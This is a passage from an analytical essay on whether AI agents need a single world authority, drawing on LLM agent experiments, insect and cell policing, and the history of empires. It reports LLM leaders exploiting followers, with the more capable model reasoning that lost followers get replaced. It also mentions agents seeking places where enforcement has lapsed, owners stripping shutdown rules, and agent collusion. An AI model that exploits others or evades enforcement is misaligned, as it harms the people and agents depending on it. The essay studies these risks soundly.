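Here 0% is the worst total players could achieve and 100% is the best. Small groups did better partly by luck, because a group of four will sometimes consist entirely of cooperative assistants and a group of 64 almost never will. An entirely cooperative group earns so much that other users copy it.

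This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Assadi's evolutionary future, since every user makes a sensible choice and nearly all of them end up worse off. But some of the decline comes from the rules of the public goods game. The pot always doubles, so an agent that contributes 1 point gets back 0.50 in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64. Contributors also lose more in larger groups in some real problems, such as pollution, but in the flooding example each agent's own loss stayed at 2 points however many others shared the channel.

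The agents also could not talk, identify cheats, sign contracts or vote on penalties, the tools that worked in smaller experiments. Willis and colleagues suggest testing such institutions next. Ruan and Zhang have designed a test of AgentCity with up to 1,000 agents, but they published the plan before they had results. Until somebody runs such a test, it is reasonable to conclude that large groups of anonymous agents need *some* institution, but not that they need a single authority.

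Even programs meant to benefit the whole group sometimes did poorly. In the shared-resource game, groups of 64 programs from Gemini's collective set achieved only about half of the best possible result. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs did fairly well together, while groups dominated by GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish programs came close to the worst possible total. Testing a single agent would not have revealed these differences.

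Lee and colleagues argue that when trading programs follow preset strategies, the firms that run them are the real society. The programs here adapted to other players' moves within a game but could not change their strategies, so the users did all the learning.

### Why leaders of large groups can exploit members

Agents that cannot cooperate as equals might choose a leader, which is roughly Hobbes's solution. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) analyses what happens when agents may join a leader's group, leave it, or stay independent. Members split a group's fixed running cost equally, so each member's share falls as the group grows. But the leader can use its position to take something from a member. The member's main protection is to leave, which raises the leader's share of the cost.

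That protection weakens as the group grows. If the running cost is 100 and a group of three loses a member, the leader's share rises from 33.3 to 50. In a group of ten, it rises only from 10 to 11.1, so the leader loses little when a member leaves.

The model uses six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of agents in the group, including the leader | to be found |
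| κ | Running cost of the group in each round | 100 |
| d | What the leader takes from an exploited member in each round | 10 |
| L | Number of rounds that members must stay before they may leave | 1 or 5 |
| δ | Probability, after each round, that the interaction continues | 0.9 |
| α | Probability that an exploited member notices and leaves at the next opportunity | 0.8 |

A leader that exploits one member gains d in each of the L rounds before the member can leave. Because the interaction may end early, the expected gain is d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). If the member then leaves, the leader's cost rises by κ/(m − 1) − κ/m, which equals κ/(m(m − 1)), in every later round. The expected loss is ακδ^L/(m(m − 1)(1 − δ)). The leader has no reason to exploit anyone if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives the condition

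m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

With the example values and L = 1, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 100 × 0.9 / (10 × 0.1) = 72. Since 9 × 8 = 72, the largest accountable group has nine agents. At that size, a leader that exploits somebody expects to gain 10 and lose 10. With ten agents, the expected loss falls to 8 while the gain stays at 10, so the leader would exploit somebody.

If members must stay for five rounds, δ^L falls to about 0.59 and the right-hand side to about 11.5. A group of three meets the condition, because 3 × 2 = 6 is below 11.5, but a group of four narrowly fails, because 4 × 3 = 12. Longer commitments make the condition harder to meet.

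| Rounds before members may leave | Chance that an exploited member leaves | Largest accountable group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.8 | none |
| any | 0 | none |

In the last row, members never notice exploitation or have no way to leave, so the threat of leaving cannot restrain any group's leader.

Very small groups have the opposite problem, because they may save a follower too little to make up for the control it gives up over its own affairs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count this as a loss, ℓ, in each round. If ℓ is 60, joining a group of two isn't worthwhile, because it saves only 50 of the running cost. A group of three saves 66.7. If members could leave every round, acceptable groups would then have three to nine agents, so 30 agents would need at least four leaders. If members had to stay for five rounds, the only acceptable arrangement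 would be ten groups of three.

This is an argument for polycentric governance over a single ruler. In a group of a million agents, one agent leaving would raise the leader's cost by about a ten-billionth of a point. A world government would have a further advantage over its subjects because they could not leave for another government.

But the formula covers only the threat that one member will leave. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues stress that larger groups can exist and may still be worth joining. They add that audits, legal penalties, reputation or members leaving together could keep the leaders of larger groups honest. In an experiment they cite, Chilean fishers often formed one big group when monitoring was cheap, but split into many small ones without monitoring.

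The result also depends on how the leader benefits from its members. In the model, each extra member is worth less to the leader than the one before. If every member also paid the leader a fee of 1.5 a round, then with L = 1 the leader would lose more from a member leaving than the 10 it gained by exploitation, however large the group was. A government that depends on taxes may therefore have good reason to treat its taxpayers well, but this reason applies only if they can leave.

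### Thirty agents choose their leaders

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tested the idea on groups of 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. They ran five matched pairs of simulations. In each pair, one simulation had a centralised start, with a randomly chosen agent leading all the others. The other had a decentralised start. All the agents began independent, some volunteered to lead, and the rest could join a randomly chosen volunteer or stay independent.

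Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds. The running cost was 1 a round, followers lost 0.6 for giving up control, and a leader could take 0.4 from each follower it exploited. Exploited followers always noticed and had to leave at the end of the period. With these values and a 99% chance of continuing after each round, the acceptable group size in theory is three to seven agents. Agents could also step down as leaders, start new groups, and sometimes return to a leader they had left.

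| | Centralised start | Decentralised start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of acceptable size | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Time that followers spent exploited, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Followers' share of those gains | −4.4% | 8.1% |

Several centres of authority appeared in all ten simulations, but they did not last. Agents joined larger groups to save money, and some groups grew to 14 members. Their leaders exploited followers, who left to join other groups or start new ones, and the cycle repeated. No simulation settled into the stable set of small groups that the theory allows.

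The followers gained very little from this movement. After a centralised start, they were worse off as a group than if every agent had stayed independent, because leaders took more than the entire benefit of cooperation. Followers did better after a decentralised start, but the experiment had only five pairs, so the researchers describe the difference without claiming a general rule.

Leaving failed to restrain the leaders mainly because they could replace the followers who left. The formula assumes that a follower who leaves is gone for good, but in the simulations new followers arrived and old ones came back. Some leaders explicitly counted on this when they decided whom to exploit. Competition between leaders protects followers only if a bad leader has trouble recruiting. Each agent knew only how a leader had treated it, so a public record of exploitation might have helped, though the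 poor results for reputation in *CoopEval* suggest that it might not have helped much.

The leaders in each simulation were also copies of the same model, so a follower who left one Luna leader for another had limited reason to expect better treatment. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that authority can be formally divided among many centres that all make similar decisions, but they did not test how closely the leaders' choices matched.

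The researchers also tested whether a more capable model would lead differently. They gave GPT-6 Sol the situations that Luna had faced, with the same rules and history, and asked it to decide what to do. Both models nearly always volunteered to lead: in 4,551 decisions, Luna did so 96.5% of the time and Sol 99.2%. They differed more in how they used power. Over 1,988 decisions, Sol began exploiting at least one more follower 41.8% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Luna. In groups of more than seven, the figures were 44% for Sol and 28% for Luna. When Luna did exploit more followers, it chose about 82% of those available, compared with 74% for Sol.

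Even in groups of three to seven, where the theory predicts that leaders will not exploit others, Luna started new exploitation in 21% of decisions and Sol in 31%.

The models' written explanations suggest a reason for the difference. In the 440 cases where Sol exploited and Luna did not, Luna wrote mostly about the higher costs it would face after losing followers, while Sol wrote mostly about how others would replace them. Such explanations may not reveal what caused a decision, but Sol's expectation was plausible because leaders in the simulations often recovered their numbers. A more capable leader may be better at noticing when it can get away with exploitation.

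Sol never led a group whose members reacted to its choices, so nobody knows how 30 Sol agents would have fared together. Every agent also had instructions to maximise its own payoff, with exploitation labelled "alternative treatment". The experiment measures how these models lead when they have a selfish goal and a neutral name for taking other agents' points. An owner who wanted a trustworthy leader would presumably give it different instructions, but its followers couldn't check them.

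## What biology suggests: cells, insect colonies and genes

Experiments with groups of AI agents go back only a few years, but genes, cells and insects have faced similar conflicts for many millions of years. Several times, they have become parts of a larger unit that keeps its members from competing too hard. The human body, in which trillions of cells cooperate with few exceptions, supports the case for a government only if some central part of the body does the policing.

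The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these mergers major transitions. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* explains that after such a transition, things that could once reproduce on their own can reproduce only as part of the larger unit. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also included human societies, but these fit less well because people can still have children without belonging to any particular state.

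Kinship partly explains why competition among the parts doesn't wreck the whole. A gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives that carry the same gene. But this can't explain partnerships between unrelated species. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, surveyed cases from genomes to such partnerships and found enforcement (actions that evolved at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour) at every level. They also built six mathematical models of real examples. Selfish types undermined cooperation in all six, and enforcement then evolved under a wide range of conditions, though less readily when it reduced the enforcer's own reproductive success.

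Biologists still disagree about how much enforcement contributed to the transitions themselves. According to *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, some think its role was marginal when the merging parts were close relatives.

### Cells that kill themselves

An animal starts as a single cell, so all its cells begin with the same genes. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the body's eggs or sperm carry copies of the same genes. Evolution can therefore favour genes that make liver cells serve the body.

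Mutation undoes this common interest. A mutant cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants within the body, until the body dies and they die too. *Principles of cooperation across systems* describes cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation. Healthy cells limit their own division, die when they should, split up the work, share resources and look after their surroundings.

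Animals have several defences against cancer that work without instructions from the brain. A cell with damaged DNA often kills itself. Humans have one copy of TP53, a gene involved in this response, while elephants have several, and elephant cells kill themselves more readily. Ågren and colleagues suggest that this may be why elephants, despite their size, die of cancer less often than people do. Neighbouring cells can also push a cancerous clump out of a tissue, and immune cells destroy tumour cells.

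Cell suicide can evolve because the cell's genes survive in the rest of the body. Developers could imitate it by building a shutdown rule into every AI agent. But an owner whose agent shuts itself down loses its work and may gain little from the safety of other people's agents, so owners would have a reason to remove the rule.

The body's defences sometimes fail. A facial tumour spreads from one Tasmanian devil to another, apparently because the animals vary too little in the genes that help the immune system recognise foreign tissue. The tumour threatens the whole species, although the devils seem to be evolving resistance. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* points out that cells that cheat the body can also cooperate with one another. Their cooperation is much like the collusion that Hendrycks fears among AI agents.

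### Who polices a beehive

A honeybee queen lays nearly all the eggs in her hive, but workers have ovaries too. They cannot mate, but unfertilised bee eggs develop into males, so a worker can have sons.

A worker is related to her own sons by 0.5 and to the queen's sons, her brothers, by 0.25. If the queen had mated with only one male, a worker would be related to other workers' sons, her nephews, by 0.375, so she should prefer them to brothers. But queens mate with 10 to 20 males, which makes most workers half-sisters. With ten mates, a worker's relatedness to her nephews falls to 0.15. She then passes on the most genes if she lays eggs herself and stops every other worker from laying.

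Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, found that workers stop one another from reproducing. As Ratnieks describes in *Male Production*, the researchers put worker-laid and queen-laid eggs into neighbouring cells of a comb, then placed the comb in another hive, behind a screen that the queen could not pass. An hour later, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone and the queen-laid ones remained. Workers in all 15 hives made this distinction.

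In such experiments, workers also destroyed many of the queen's eggs, which made policing look wasteful. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) measured losses among eggs that nobody had moved, to test whether handling had caused the earlier losses.

| Eggs | Share that workers destroyed |
|---|---|
| Worker-laid, moved with forceps | about 98% |
| Queen-laid, moved with forceps | about 50% |
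| Queen-laid, left in place in cells for males | 9.6% over two days |
| Queen-laid, left in place in cells for workers | 4.1% over two days |

Policing is therefore fairly accurate under normal conditions. The queen also replaced most of the eggs that workers removed by mistake.

The conflict continues, though. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) estimated that workers lay about 7% of a hive's male eggs, although only around one worker in 10,000 lays any. In his tests, other workers destroyed half the remaining worker-laid eggs about every 27 minutes. Only one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

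Policing also discourages workers from laying eggs in the first place. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculated what would happen without it. A worker that starts laying replaces less closely related males with her own sons, but this gain shrinks as more workers do the same, and the colony loses her labour. In a large colony, the gain and the loss balance when the share of workers laying eggs is

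(1 − r) / (1 + r)

where r is the relatedness between workers. If the queen has mated once, r is 0.75 and the formula gives 14%. In honeybees r is about 0.3, which gives 54%. About 40% of workers do lay eggs in hives that have lost their queen, where policing stops. In hives with a queen, between 0.01% and 0.1% do. The comparison is imperfect, because a queenless hive is dying and its workers have less to lose.

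Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) also compared honeybees with nine species of wasp. In species that destroyed worker-laid eggs more reliably, fewer workers laid eggs. Where workers were more closely related, more of them laid eggs while the queen was alive, probably because close relatives police one another less. Closer kinship went with less egg-laying only when the queen was gone. *The evolution of competition and policing* reports that theory and wasp data both suggest policing is heaviest in the least related groups. Ten species are a small sample, but the pattern is encouraging for AI agents with different owners, which have no kinship to rely on.

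Some dwarf honeybee workers in Asia escape policing by laying eggs in other colonies that have lost their queens and stopped policing. An AI agent could similarly look for a country or a platform where enforcement has lapsed.

### What queens control

In many small insect colonies, one animal polices the rest. Bumblebee queens, for example, kill eggs that workers lay. According to Ratnieks, this works while the nest is small, but no queen could check a honeybee hive of up to 50,000 workers. When workers police each other, the number of police grows with the colony. Central policing therefore works best in the smallest insect societies, while the case for world government depends on it working in very large ones.

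Relatedness matters as well as size. Workers police one another in all seven of the species studied where they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of the 34 where they are not. Policing by members also depends on punishment carrying little risk for the punisher, and a bee risks little by destroying an egg.

The queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* has a mixed system. A single female does all the breeding. *Pretender punishment induced by chemical signalling in a queenless ant* describes how she marks a challenger with a chemical, and low-ranking ants then punish the challenger for her. This is closer to how human governments work, because the leader identifies the offender and the members supply the force.

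Honeybee workers control which larvae become queens. They raise a few in special cells on royal jelly and give the rest too little food to develop into queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about half of female larvae would become queens if they could choose, but only about one in 10,000 does. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, all female larvae grow up in identical closed cells, so workers cannot use food to control which ones become queens. Up to 20% do, and the workers kill the surplus.

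A society without a ruler can therefore be extremely coercive. The hunter-gatherers whom Boehm described also police would-be leaders collectively, but to stay equal. Among bees, collective policing keeps almost every member from reproducing. Whether AI agents policing one another would protect freedom better than a government would depend on which rules they enforced.

### The parliament of genes

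Biologists call a gene selfish if it spreads by harming the organism that carries it, although genes have no aims. A gene on one chromosome of a pair normally enters half of a male's sperm. A "driver" gene destroys sperm that lack it, so it ends up in more than half of those that survive.

Suppose that all the surviving sperm carry the driver, but the male has 20% fewer offspring as a result. If he would have had 10 offspring, he now has 8, and all 8 inherit the driver instead of an average of 5. A gene on any other chromosome still enters half the sperm, so the average number of offspring that inherit it falls from 5 to 4. A mutation on another chromosome that disables the driver will therefore tend to spread.

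The biologist Egbert Leigh compared this situation to a "parliament of genes", in which the majority suppresses a member that harms the rest. This happens without planning or voting. The majority matters because the driver's success harms many genes, so a mutation that stops it can arise in many places.

Suppression can evolve quickly. In the 1970s biologists detected the P element, a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the genome, in a species of fruit fly. American populations of the fly evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years. Suppression doesn't necessarily remove the DNA, however, and sequences of this self-copying type make up around half of the human genome.

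Partnerships between unrelated species are a closer parallel to AI agents with different owners, and some of these partnerships do have a centre. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Many of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, and in most animals the mitochondria keep only a dozen or so. The bobtail squid, which uses glowing bacteria to hunt and hide, controls which bacteria enter its light organ and harms those that don't produce light. Ågren and colleagues observe that unequal power makes enforcement easier, and that the enforcer can be either a single powerful individual or a majority.

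So members police one another mainly in groups of similar individuals, while a much stronger partner may police alone. An AI system far more capable than the rest would be more like the squid than a worker bee.

### Minds that accept deletion

Copied minds might cooperate more closely than bees do. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers emulations, the computer copies of human brains that Bostrom calls uploads. Some emulations might be willing to die for aims they shared with their copies, and Shulman calls a group of such emulations a superorganism. He extended the argument to AI in a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

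A superorganism could save a worker's mind at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The superorganism could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the most successful and delete the others. Emulations that cared about their own survival would rather escape deletion. But if copying had driven wages down to the price of computing, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid these emulations for the computers that kept them alive.

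Shulman doesn't think accepting deletion requires a strange new kind of mind. In one survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a working copy elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard being deleted, while a copy from the previous night carries on, as no worse than forgetting an evening out.

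Such groups would also be dangerous in war. Suppose a surprise attack would wipe out an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Minds that care about themselves would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism would only have to replace its losses, which would take a little over three months if its population doubled every month.

The same willingness to be deleted might make treaties easier to enforce. Two powers that distrusted each other could check for violations with inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side. The inspectors would send only short, public messages and regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, so that neither side could use them as spies. As more powers joined, the system could grow into a singleton. Shulman recognises the danger in this, since copies that a ruler replaced before their loyalty weakened could enforce a permanent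 totalitarian state as well as a liberal constitution.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson separates two arguments in Shulman's paper. The abstract argument is that coordination brings huge gains, shared values make it easier, and sharing values takes little effort, so evolution should generally lead to superorganisms. The concrete argument is that emulations in particular can share values with little effort, because others can copy, test and delete them.

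Hanson counters the abstract argument by pointing out that both species and human organisations share values strongly on small scales and weakly on large ones. A firm's staff, for example, have more in common than a nation's citizens do. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may change in the process, so finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. Even creatures with identical values can coordinate badly. If sharing values became easier, he would expect somewhat larger groups, but nothing close to one group covering the world.

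His objection to the concrete argument is that copying a single mind sacrifices specialisation, since the copy that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. Property rights, contracts and trade can also provide most of the gains. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for computing. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from copies of *other* people, and extending those rights to their own copies would require little more.

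Clonal ants offer a partial test of whether copies stay loyal. Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013), in *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, watched 11 colonies of a queenless ant species whose nestmates are almost genetically identical. The ants in a colony normally all lay eggs in the same period, then stop while they feed the larvae. When some ants stayed fertile at the wrong time, their nestmates dragged them out of the nest, held them down, and bit and stung them for hours or days, often until they died.

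The attacked ants had the same genes as their attackers, so differences in how those genes were switched on probably explain most of the disobedience. Copied minds could likewise diverge through experience, as Hanson expects. But the researchers estimated that only 0.09% to 0.9% of the ants were attacked, which suggests that policing near-identical copies need not be a large burden. Shulman's plan to replace copies after a short time would reduce that burden further.

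AI agents can also be copies of one another and still be rivals, like the leaders and followers that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied. Copies of a mind share aims only if those aims concern the group. Hanson's point about specialisation may be weaker for AI agents than for emulations, since one language model can already do many kinds of work under different instructions.

### How far AI agents resemble cells

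The cells and genes in a body mostly share a fate, because they all lose if it dies young. Ågren and colleagues compare them to passengers in the same boat, who can still come into conflict but all have a reason to protect the boat. The agents of one company are in a similar position if its bankruptcy would shut them all down. The fates of the world's agents are much less closely tied. They all need electricity and networks, but an agent with backups in several countries could survive the collapse of most of its neighbours.

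Leaving is also easier for an agent than for a cell. A liver cell cannot leave the body and live by itself, and this dependence makes a transition complete. Other forms of cooperation last without it. A bumblebee that finds too little nectar in a plant may leave, remember the plant and not return. Some reef fish let smaller "cleaner" fish eat their parasites, and if a cleaner bites them instead, they chase it or go elsewhere. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that cleaners cheat less after a chase. These partners never merge, and nobody rules them. They are a better model than a body for agents that trade across borders, provided that a cheat cannot easily find new victims.

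The most serious difference is that a cell has no interests, so it cannot be wronged. The immune system kills some healthy cells by mistake without wronging them, and a beehive can lose one male egg in ten because the queen lays more. If an AI agent also had no interests, its owner could often make up for a wrongful deletion by restoring it from a backup. But a government that wrongly imprisoned one person in ten would be monstrous even if the economy did not suffer. Evolution favours enforcement that helps the genes behind it to spread, even when it harms individuals, so the success of enforcement in nature is not evidence that people could accept the same methods.

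### Competition between the larger units

No organism has ever included all life. After cells merged into bodies, competition continued between the bodies. That competition helped preserve cooperation inside each body, because bodies with weak defences against cancer tended to leave fewer descendants.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies a version of the Price equation to companies that use AI agents. The equation divides evolutionary change into selection between groups and selection within them. If only one group exists, the between-group part is zero.

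For example, suppose two groups contain 100 agents each. Cooperators help everyone in their group, so the number of copies each cheat leaves is 1 plus the fraction of cooperators in its group. Each cooperator leaves 0.1 fewer copies than a cheat in the same group, because helping uses resources.

| Group | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative | 80% | 79.1% |
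| Mostly cheats | 20% | 18.6% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 54.5% |
| The same 200 agents in a single group | 50% | 48.3% |

Cooperators' share falls within each of the two groups but rises in the population as a whole, because the more cooperative group grows faster. If there were only one group, their share would fall. Without policing, the overall gain would not last, because cheats would keep spreading within each group.

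A worldwide authority could stop the decline with a penalty that reduced each cheat's copies by more than 0.1. In nature, a group that stopped enforcing such a penalty would risk losing out to groups that still did. A worldwide authority would have no rival groups, so its officials could neglect the penalty indefinitely without being outgrown.

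## What history suggests: states, empires and failed world authorities

No government has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no record of how officials without rivals behave. Some historical cases partly test the claims used to argue for a single authority, but they all involve people rather than AI agents.

### Farming as a change nobody chose

The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical example of competition overriding choice. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their communities were larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake because nobody made the decision.

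Ancient DNA supports this account for much of Europe. According to *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, farmers whose ancestors came from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, arrived in Denmark about 5,900 years ago. The population changed abruptly, with local hunter-gatherers contributing few genes to later generations. About 1,000 years later, immigrants with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced those farmers just as quickly. But *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* found that one population stayed in the lower Dnipro valley, in Ukraine, for more than 4,000 years, throughout the period when farming transformed the rest of Europe. DNA also can't show whether newcomers killed the locals, infected them or had more children.

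It is less certain that farming made people's lives worse. Hunger and illness in childhood can stunt growth, so archaeologists use height as a rough measure of health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 analyses from several continents. Archaeology's *Europe's First Farmers May Have Been Shorter Than Expected* (2022) reports that early farmers in parts of Europe were about 3.8 cm (1.5 inches) shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. But when the researchers behind that figure adjusted more fully for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* gives a 12% probability of a gap that large arising by chance.

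In *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (2023), Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues measured 3,507 skeletons from seven regions. In some regions, people had started getting smaller before they began farming. In China and the Levant, where people domesticated crops themselves over a long period, body size stayed fairly stable. In central and northern Europe, body size increased at about the time people evolved the ability to digest milk as adults.

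Skeletons can also be a misleading guide to health, because disease takes time to mark bone. Someone who dies quickly may show no damage, while someone who survives for years does. A healthier population can therefore leave sicker-looking remains, as McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Optimism to Opportunity*.

Diamond's verdict therefore goes further than the evidence supports, but farming could have been a change nobody chose even if it did no harm to farmers' health. The hunter-gatherers of Denmark disappeared regardless of how tall their successors grew. The same mechanism could easily apply to AI agents, with computers in place of land, and it could work much faster. But governments and AI developers can talk to one another and foresee at least some of what is coming, whereas Stone Age people couldn't coordinate across a continent or have known where the change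 was leading. The spread of farming is good evidence that competition decides the outcome when nobody can coordinate, but not that coordination would fail.

### Whether political units keep growing

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because of a trend toward larger political units that Robert Wright described in *Nonzero* (1999). People lived first in bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they now also have regional alliances and global institutions. If the trend continues, it will end with a single political unit for the whole world.

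The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues more boldly, in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, that politics will keep changing until it produces a world state. In his view, individuals and groups struggle to have others recognise them as persons with standing of their own. Without a common government, they can pursue this struggle by war, which becomes more destructive as weapons improve, so any arrangement short of a world state is unstable. Wendt allows that progress may stall for long periods and that many routes lead to the same end.

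Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that this theory relies on people's choices to drive the process, yet apparently doesn't let those choices change where it ends. Shannon would rather ask which conditions might make a world state possible. Wendt's claim is also very hard to test, since he can treat any failure to form a world state as a delay.

There has been no steady trend toward larger states since Rome. The historian Walter Scheidel estimates in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the Roman Empire contained more than 80% of Europe's population, while no later power has had more than about 20%. Every empire that didn't turn into a nation state eventually broke up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because European empires dissolved. These breakups need not have been disasters for most of the people involved. Kemp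 argues in *The rewards of ruin* that a society's collapse often had advantages for everyone outside its elite.

Size also matters less for survival than it used to. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Such a country is hard for a larger one to absorb.

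This history is not a reliable guide to how large a group of AI agents could become. Empires had to rule distant provinces through governors who might rebel and messages that took weeks. A government made of AI agents could send copies of a trusted official everywhere and hear from them within seconds. That would remove some of the old limits on size, though it wouldn't make worldwide rule inevitable.

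### Divided Europe and imperial China

Scheidel argues more broadly that Europe became rich because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. According to figures from his book quoted in Marginal Revolution's post *Escape from Rome* (2019), a single power dominated East Asia in 68% of the years between 220 BCE and 1875, while in Europe several powers balanced one another in 98% of the years he counted.

In a Stanford News interview, *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says* (2019), Walter Scheidel grants that empires brought peace and stability, but says that rulers without rivals tended to stifle experiments and dissent because they wanted to keep things as they were. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama, 2021) gives examples of how rivalry between states made a difference. A European thinker whose ideas offended one ruler could flee to another,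 and no ruler could suppress an idea across the continent. China's Ming dynasty sent great fleets overseas in the early fifteenth century, then ended the voyages when opinion at court changed. Columbus, by contrast, could try Spain after Portugal turned him down.

Rivalry also affected how rulers treated their own subjects. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, argues that rulers want absolute power, nobles want to avoid paying taxes, and commoners want neither taxes nor military service. Frequent war forced them to compromise, because states that couldn't cooperate internally did not last. Poland-Lithuania lost that ability, and its neighbours divided it up in the eighteenth century. This selection between groups disappears when only one group exists.

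The main criticism of Scheidel's theory is that nobody knows how much division mattered. Europe also had coal, unusual marriage customs, a powerful independent church and easier access to the Americas. Historians have only one Europe to study, so they can't isolate the effect of any one factor. Koyama adds that the book treats India and the Middle East much more briefly than Europe and China. The contrast with China is also not so clear, because China was often divided and at war before 1683.

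Turchin finds the link between rivalry and innovation convincing, and China's own periods of division offer a partial test of it. He notes that Confucianism and Taoism date from a period of warring states, and that gunpowder weapons developed rapidly when China was divided but hardly at all when it was united.

The link between rivalry and liberty is weaker. Turchin doubts that power-sharing *within* European states did much for their development, and he cites archaeologists who dispute that democracy was a European invention. In Rorotoko, Scheidel acknowledges that Europe's division caused a lot of suffering there and around the world. He also thinks competition between states drove Europeans to build colonies overseas. If so, the rivalry that gave dissidents in Paris somewhere to flee also led to the conquest of Mexico and Peru.

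If several authorities governed AI agents, people could compare the results and leave a bad one. Scheidel's evidence supports that idea, but Europe's many states also fought each other for centuries, mostly with weapons that could not have ended civilisation. Unity had dangers too. Koyama reports that wars were more common in Europe, but that the most devastating ones before modern times took place in China. He also describes how the Greek and Italian city-states grew rich but were eventually too small to afford to defend themselves against larger neighbours. In experiments by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, leaders had more reason to exploit members as groups grew, so protection from outsiders and from one's own leaders may require groups of different sizes.

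### The American states, 1781 to 1789

Sovereign powers have sometimes merged without conquest. The thirteen American states did so in two steps, and the first failed. Under the Articles of Confederation, each state kept its sovereignty and had one vote in Congress. Congress could declare war and make treaties, but it couldn't regulate trade between the states or make them honour the peace treaty with Britain. The states often sent only part of the money Congress requested. In 1781 Congress proposed a 5% duty on imports to pay its war debts. Any change to the Articles required every state's consent, so Rhode Island's refusal was enough to block the duty.

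Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 15 (1787) that the national government under the Articles of Confederation was weak because it made laws for states instead of individuals. A court can fine a smuggler, but compelling a whole state may take an army. The Constitution, which replaced the Articles in 1789, let the federal government tax people and enforce its laws against them directly.

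An international authority over AI agents would face a similar choice. If it could only tell governments to restrain the agents in their countries, it would depend on them much as Congress depended on the states. If it could shut down agents directly, it would be more effective but also much closer to a world government.

The merger was not entirely voluntary. The framers dropped the rule of unanimity and required only nine states to ratify the Constitution. Rhode Island held out until 1790 and joined after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it. Enslaved people and Native nations had no say. Leaving was much harder than joining. When eleven southern states tried to secede in 1860 and 1861, the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. Those states wanted to protect slavery, so a right to leave would not have made everyone freer.

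The American case shows that independent powers can create an authority above themselves by mostly peaceful means. But the American states were unusually well placed to do it because they shared a language, had just fought a war together, and still had European empires on their borders. A world government would have no foreign enemy to unite its members, unless dangerous AI agents filled that role.

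### The Baruch Plan

Fear of a technology might be enough to bring about a world government. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks another catastrophe could speed up the creation of a singleton. Conditions in 1946 were about as favourable as they have ever been, because atomic bombs had just destroyed two cities and only the United States knew how to make them.

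In December 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Meanwhile, as Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, recounts, the Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb with information from spies at Los Alamos. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan in March 1946, written mostly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority with unusually broad powers:

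- It would own and control all uranium and thorium mining in the world.
- It would oversee nuclear research and production everywhere.
- It would send inspectors to look for secret weapons programmes.
- It would license countries to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

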